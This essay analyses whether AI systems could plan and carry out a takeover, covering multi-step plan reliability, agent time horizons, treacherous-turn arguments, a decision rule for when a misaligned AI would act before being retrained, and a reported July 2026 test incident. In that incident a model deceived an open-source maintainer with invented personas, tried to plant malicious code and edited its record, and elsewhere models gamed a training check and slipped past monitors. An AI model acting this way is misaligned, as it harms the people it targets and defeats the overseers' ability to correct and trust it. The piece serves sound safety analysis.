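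In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) compared 912 economics papers that models had produced from start to finish with 41 human papers from two leading journals, and attributed about 71 percent of the gap in quality to the ideas and 29 percent to the execution. However, language models did all the scoring, and very selective editors had already accepted the human papers.

Neither study measured how opinions of a plan change when somebody tries it, but a smaller one, Li and Chen's *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), comes closer. It used 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of the version researchers had carried out and a rewrite nobody had tested. A judge who read only the final text preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and being able to search the literature didn't prevent this. Rewriting can apparently make a plan more attractive without adding any evidence that it works.

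### Forty steps

A plan may also fail because it is long, even if every step is sound. Suppose a plan has forty steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of success. The whole plan then has about a 13 percent chance of success (0.95⁴⁰). At 99 percent per step, the chance is 67 percent.

Planners can also notice failures and try again. If p is the reliability of one attempt and d is the share of failures that the planner notices and retries once, each step succeeds with probability

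p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, this is 0.988, and forty such steps all succeed about 62 percent of the time.

| Failures noticed and retried once | 95% per attempt | 99% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 67% |
| Half | 35% | 82% |
| Four in five | 62% | 92% |
| All | 90% | 99.6% |

Noticing four failures in five is therefore worth almost as much to the weaker planner as making only a fifth as many mistakes.

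These figures assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, a plan with forty steps, each 95 percent likely to succeed, could work anywhere from 0 to 95 percent of the time. It would work 95 percent of the time if all the failures fell on the same occasions, as when one storm would stop every stage of a convoy, and never if the failures were spread out so that every attempt hit at least one.

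An opponent usually makes a plan less likely to succeed, because the opponent often notices the same failures the planner does. Suppose each attempt has a 95 percent chance of success until the first failure alerts the opponent, and an 80 percent chance from then on, including the retry. If the planner still catches four failures in five, the chance of completing the plan falls from 62 to about 24 percent. An opponent can also look for the weakest step, so a plan's average reliability may be a poor guide to whether it would work.

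Some steps can't be retried, such as moving a convoy during a one-day truce. If ten of the forty steps are like this and nobody reacts to the plan, its chance of success falls from 62 percent to 42 percent.

The arithmetic understates the chance of success in one respect, because it counts any departure from the original plan as failure. Cortés's first method failed completely in 1520, and he took Tenochtitlan the next year by a different one. A planner may be much more likely to succeed eventually than to carry out the first plan as written, provided that the planner survives the failure and the opponent doesn't make better use of the time.

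### How long agents work alone

METR measures how reliably AI agents complete long tasks using the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes half of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

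The growth trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. For Opus 4.6, METR's range of uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because there were few very long tasks and researchers had often guessed how long those would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

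Doublings of the time horizon aren't equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents do much worse on the work that companies actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that the company's own staff delegated to agents. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, the agents finished these shares without anyone stepping in:

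| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the improvement may come from staff choosing better tasks to delegate. The horizon is far shorter for a success rate of 80 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which is about nine minutes.

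OpenAI's figures also allow a rough check of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If an agent made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. A 46 percent success rate on the shorter tasks would become 21 percent on the longer ones, but the agents managed 35 percent. They may repair some of their own mistakes. Or perhaps many of the shorter tasks failed for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request, and staff may delegate only the more straightforward long jobs. Multiplying the chances of success at each step seems to underestimate how often agents complete this kind of work, which has no opponent.

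Models probably do better on METR's tasks than on office work in large part because of how the work is checked. METR's original suite was mostly software tasks that a computer can score. The November update added some that only people can judge, including one in which models had to design an evaluation that METR might use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models are getting closer, though, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

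### Mathematics with a checker

Models have gone furthest beyond existing texts in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, found with the company's model Claude. Four days later, OpenAI released a model's proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Researchers had spent decades getting the exponent down to about 2.37, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), and many of them expected the true answer to be 2. The proof's answer was therefore not in the existing literature.

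These results are the best evidence so far that models can combine what they know into something no text contains. The Riemann proof also bears on premise 7, that they can do so at great length. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a notice from the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But Alpöge has described guiding the approach for much of the way, with Claude pulling ahead near the end.

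Lean establishes that a theorem follows from accepted assumptions but doesn't record where the ideas came from, so mathematicians have to read the two proofs to work out how far each combines known methods. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, posted a few days after the original, should make this easier. The answer matters less for takeover planning, because premise 6 requires only recombination. If the proofs mostly combine known methods, they are examples of that, and if they introduce a new kind of method, models can do more than the premise requires.

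Proofs are a limited comparison for strategy because a checker can test each line of a proof, and strategic plans have no equivalent. Without a checker, a proof of 17 million lines written at one mistake per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of being flawless. If a model got each line right only half of the time, but a checker rejected every wrong line and the model could try each one up to 30 times, its chance of completing all 17 million lines would be about 98 percent. Real proofs are harder, because a correct line may not help to complete the proof, but the checker still prevents a hidden error from invalidating the lines that depend on it.

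Errors can go unnoticed even in mathematics. OpenAI released a batch of results on October 6, 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A wrong belief about how an army will react would be harder to find than a sign error, because a reader can't identify it from the text of the plan alone.

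The proof checker Lean can verify a proof, but somebody still has to read the theorem's statement to check that it is the one people wanted. Strategic goals are harder to state than theorems. A planner could meet a goal of delivering 240 tonnes of flour to a besieged city and still fail to feed most of its residents, because one faction had taken all of it.

### What could check a strategic plan

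A program can reliably check some parts of a plan, such as whether its quantities, dates and promises agree. It would catch a planner who changed the route but kept the number of trucks the old route needed. Other parts have to be tried in the world, and checks on what other people will do are the least reliable.

| Part of the convoy plan | A check before the day | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
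| Loads, truck numbers and dates agree | A program recalculates them | Wrong figures at the start |
| Trucks can use the mountain road | Drive one loaded truck up it | Rain, or wear from 29 more trucks |
| Crews can load in time | Rehearse | Tiredness and fear |
| The army keeps to the truce | Study past truces, or send one truck | A change of mind when the full convoy arrives |

Researchers can try to check whether a plan would work by simulating it, which takes less effort than carrying it out. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models write plans for a simulated battle and tested them against several opponents, including a simple one, one that relied on the language model GLM-5, and one that used a model the researchers had trained to predict movements. The side with the plan had to follow it exactly. The table shows how often the plans succeeded in the easier of two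 scenarios.

| Model that wrote the plans | Simple opponent | GLM-5 as opponent | Predicting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7% | 67% | 4% |

The figures for GLM-5 appear to come from only a few runs each. Still, the Gemini plans would have looked perfect if they had been tested only against GLM-5, and they failed more than half the time against a better opponent. A simulation's usefulness is limited by how realistic its opponent is, and nobody has the data to build a realistic opponent for an AI takeover.

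Huang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans by reading them, and then ranked the same plans by simulation. The rankings from reading were quite similar to those from simulation. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, works out at 0.82 for the language model and 0.96 for the experts. Huang and colleagues stress the disagreements, such as a plan that the language model put fourth and the simulation put sixth. Reading was a much poorer guide in the experiment with 43 research projects, where scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly related. Seven plans from one system are too few to settle anything, but it is plausible that readers can judge a plan better when it will be carried out in a world with known rules.

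Trials can also help a planner improve its plans, which is more useful than only judging the final one. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models proposed ways to train small language models, a program tested each proposal automatically, and the models used the results to write the next batch. On one task, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent achieved by the best student on a Stanford course. On the other, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Learning from earlier results worked considerably better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback.

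That success took up to 500 ideas on one task and 800 on the other, and a bad idea wasted only computing time. The search also needed safeguards against the models, which several times during early development gave the program access to the words it was supposed to predict. This produced excellent scores but didn't improve the method. A planner that practises against a simulated society could likewise produce a plan that exploits mistakes in the simulation. Reinforcement learning on the same tests was less successful than the search, because it raised the average result but not the best one, and the model settled on a few simple ideas.

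Rehearsals and small trials avoid the simulator's mistakes, but a rehearsal tests only the planner's own side, and a trial that involves the opponent also gives the opponent information. For example, an army that inspects one truck during a trial learns what to look for in later ones. An AI could test its supply and bargaining skills in ordinary business without revealing its plan, but it could not test there whether soldiers and officials would obey it.

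## Whether deception would appear before takeover skill

If an AI tested whether soldiers would obey it and they refused, people would at least have a warning. If models learn to lie long before they can plan a takeover, people might get many warnings while the stakes are still low, and could change how they train and use models. The scarcity argument implies that the time between these two developments could be long. But a system may wait to act because it is still weak, in which case people might not get these warnings.

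### Behaving well until it can win

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives two reasons why a weak AI might cooperate. It gets more from cooperation and trade than it could take by force, and good behaviour gives its developers less reason to switch it off or change its goals. Both reasons disappear once the AI is strong enough, so years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do then.

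The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because keeping up many lies quickly gets complicated. If so, an AI with bad values would give itself away before it had learned to hide them, an outcome sometimes called a "sordid stumble". Some participants in online discussions similarly expect weak systems to make the first takeover attempts, because weak systems will exist before strong ones. They add that language models may be especially bad at planning ahead and at recovering when a plan goes wrong.

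### Learning from failed attempts

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah finds it hard to imagine an AI carrying out a catastrophic treacherous turn without having tried to deceive people before. Some existing cases look like small treacherous turns, such as a robot hand that appeared to have grasped a ball but was only in front of it. Shah gives these cases little weight because the systems learned the behaviour by trial and error and weren't deliberately deceiving anyone. An AI presumably wouldn't learn to take over the world that way. If it did, it would have failed in some earlier attempts, and each failure would have been an obvious warning.

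*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) studied trial-and-error learning in a small computer game. An agent earns hearts by collecting gems for a shopkeeper. It also has a bow, which at first hits the shopkeeper half the time, and each miss carries a penalty equivalent to ten hearts. Halfway through, the bow changes so that it always hits, and an agent that kills the shopkeeper can then take hearts freely.

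Michaël Trazzi, who built the original game, wrote a simple learning program that collected gems for 100 steps and then killed the shopkeeper. But it had memorised an exact sequence of moves and failed if it started from a different square. Ashcraft and colleagues used neural networks and varied the layout. Their agents learned to collect gems and then stopped exploring, so they never discovered that treachery earned more reward. Agents attacked the shopkeeper only when the researchers trained them directly to do so. When these agents received the infallible bow partway through a game, they behaved well before and treacherously afterwards in 75 to 89 percent of games.

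These agents could learn only from outcomes they had experienced, so they fit Shah's argument well. A language model might instead predict outcomes from what it has read. If the recombination argument is right and a model can compose a sound plan from general knowledge, it would need less practice, so people would see fewer failed attempts that could serve as warnings.

### Why lies may come first

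Deception is easier for a model to learn than takeover in several respects. Novels, court records and histories of espionage are full of it. A lie can also succeed or fail within a single exchange, so a model can get feedback quickly. And many lies need only a few steps that depend on one another. To invent an excuse for a late delivery, for example, a model has to know what the customer believes, think of a plausible cause and make sure the cause fits anything the customer can check.

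If each step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a three-step excuse works about 73 percent of the time and a forty-step plan about 1.5 percent. For the plan to work as often as the excuse, each step's failure rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.8 percent.

Deceiving people for years is much harder than telling one lie, since each new statement has to fit the old ones. If many copies of a model talk to different people, their stories have to agree as well. Goertzel's argument is strongest for this kind of sustained deception, because a model that can tell a good lie but can't maintain one would probably get caught. But a treacherous turn may not require many lies. A disloyal employee can avoid suspicion mostly by doing the job well, and needs to lie only when somebody asks about loyalty.

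### How long poor planning would last

A forty-step plan is about 13 times as long as a three-step lie. If the number of steps models can manage in a plan grew as fast as METR's time horizons, which double roughly every 3.6 months, going from three steps to forty would take a little over a year. Planning against opponents will probably improve more slowly, because nobody can score millions of practice attempts at it, so the gap between deception and takeover skill could be much longer.

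Models that combine skills poorly may also improve quite suddenly. Practice on combined tasks helps more than practice on single skills, and a better harness can raise a model's performance without new training. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

AI systems that do AI research could shorten the gap further by helping to improve training and harnesses. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

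So poor composition is a reason to expect deception before takeover skill, but it doesn't guarantee much time between them.

### When a weak planner gives itself away

Whether people get a warning in that time depends on how well the AI judges its own plans. Suppose an AI wants control and cares about nothing else. It thinks it has a chance p of winning if it acts now, and expects no second attempt if it fails. If it waits for a better plan, it thinks its chance will rise to q, but there is a chance r that its developers replace or retrain it first. It will act now if

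p > (1 − r) × q

If q is 80 percent and r is 25 percent, the AI acts only when it thinks its chance is above 60 percent. The table shows four examples.

| | The AI judges its plan accurately | The AI misjudges its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weak plan, with a real chance of 10% | It waits, and people see no attempt | It thinks the chance is 70%, acts, and fails nine times in ten |
| Strong plan, with a real chance of 75% | It acts, and wins three times in four | It thinks the chance is 40%, and waits although it would probably win |

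The AI in Bostrom's scenario judges its plan accurately, so it waits until the plan is strong before acting. People who expect early public failures are assuming that the AI will overrate a weak plan. An AI that underrates a strong plan may be the most misleading, because people could take its inactivity as proof that it can't win. It might then act once it corrects its estimate, even if nothing else has changed.

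An AI that judges a weak plan accurately may still act on it if it has reason to hurry. If r rises to 90 percent, the threshold falls to 8 percent, so a 10 percent chance of success is worth taking. Developers replace their models often, so an AI could well be in this position, though it would have less reason to hurry if it expected the next model to share its aims. Weak planning therefore leads to visible failures only if the AI overrates its plan or has reason to hurry. An AI that also valued its present situation would be more patient than the formula implies.

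Running many copies of a model makes early failures more likely. If 10,000 copies each have an opportunity to act, and one in a thousand overrates its plan, about ten will try. People would see no failures only if the model judged its plans accurately nearly every time. But copies may share their mistakes, in which case they could all wait or all act together.

There is little direct evidence on how well models would judge such plans. In Payne's nuclear games, Claude noticed that a rival might be desperate but failed to predict the strike that beat it.

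### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in ten of the runs an agent also acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

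In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where the code is public and outsiders can propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers, invented people to pressure one of them to accept the code, and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

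AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the task. But Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

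The incident fits the expectation that deception appears before takeover skill. Mythos 5 deceived people over many steps and still failed at something far smaller than taking over a society. But it wasn't seeking power for its own sake, so this wasn't a failed treacherous turn. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Copies of one model therefore behaved quite differently on much the same challenge, which supports the point about rare misjudgments.

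### New combination or known method?

Mythos 5 combined skills in the sense used here, because the maintainers' responses shaped what it did next. But people had combined the same skills before. In 2024, a programmer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source program. Someone using a false name had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow. Journalists and security researchers wrote about the case at length, so Mythos 5 had very likely read about it.

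When AISI called the behaviour new, it was referring to what AI agents had done in the real world. Human attackers had long deceived software maintainers. Two parts of the incident are less like the XZ case. Mythos 5 also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants, and one agent left public offers of help for other agents working on the same challenge. Some of those agents later found and used what it had left. Researchers had already written a lot about tricking AI assistants, so the cooperation between agents is more likely to be a new combination.

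The incident is therefore only weak evidence for premise 6, that models can combine familiar parts in new ways. It fits premise 1, that performance follows examples, although Mythos 5 had a famous precedent to follow and still performed badly. The person behind the XZ attack spent years on useful work first, while Mythos 5 tried to win a stranger's trust in a day and a half, perhaps because it had only until the test ended.

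### What Mythos 5 believed about its targets

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

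Many of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. In 12 percent of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it came out in June 2026. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let models finish the task, but their evidence for that cause is indirect.

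If a model judged its chances of taking over in the same way, it would tend to overrate weak plans, making early failures more likely. But Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its target was real, which is a different mistake from misjudging whether its plan would work. It may be more realistic about practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented cybersecurity challenges, recording how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and what reasons they gave when they held back.

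| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
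| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mainly because it expected practical difficulties, so its record may be weak evidence of what it would do if the attack were easier. An AI that waits because its plan is weak would look similar to an observer.

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. They may have improved, or they may only have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network.

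### Failures that nobody notices

An early failure helps only if somebody notices it. AISI's security team discovered the July incident about three days after the behaviour began, when it spotted unusual data leaving a test system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. One dates from January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

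Motivated reasoning can also hide a failure. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of those four cases, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's own reasoning made its actions look acceptable. This weakens the hope that overconfident systems will expose themselves, since the same bad reasoning that leads a model to act may also reassure whoever reads it.

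### Limited capabilities as the main protection

In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues judged catastrophic risk low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, which is only modest reassurance. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

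The July incident supports their emphasis on capabilities, since Mythos 5 was willing to deceive people and failed largely because a maintainer was careful. It is much less certain how long limited capabilities will protect people. Before Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and prioritised the wrong information, and METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. But the tests were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.
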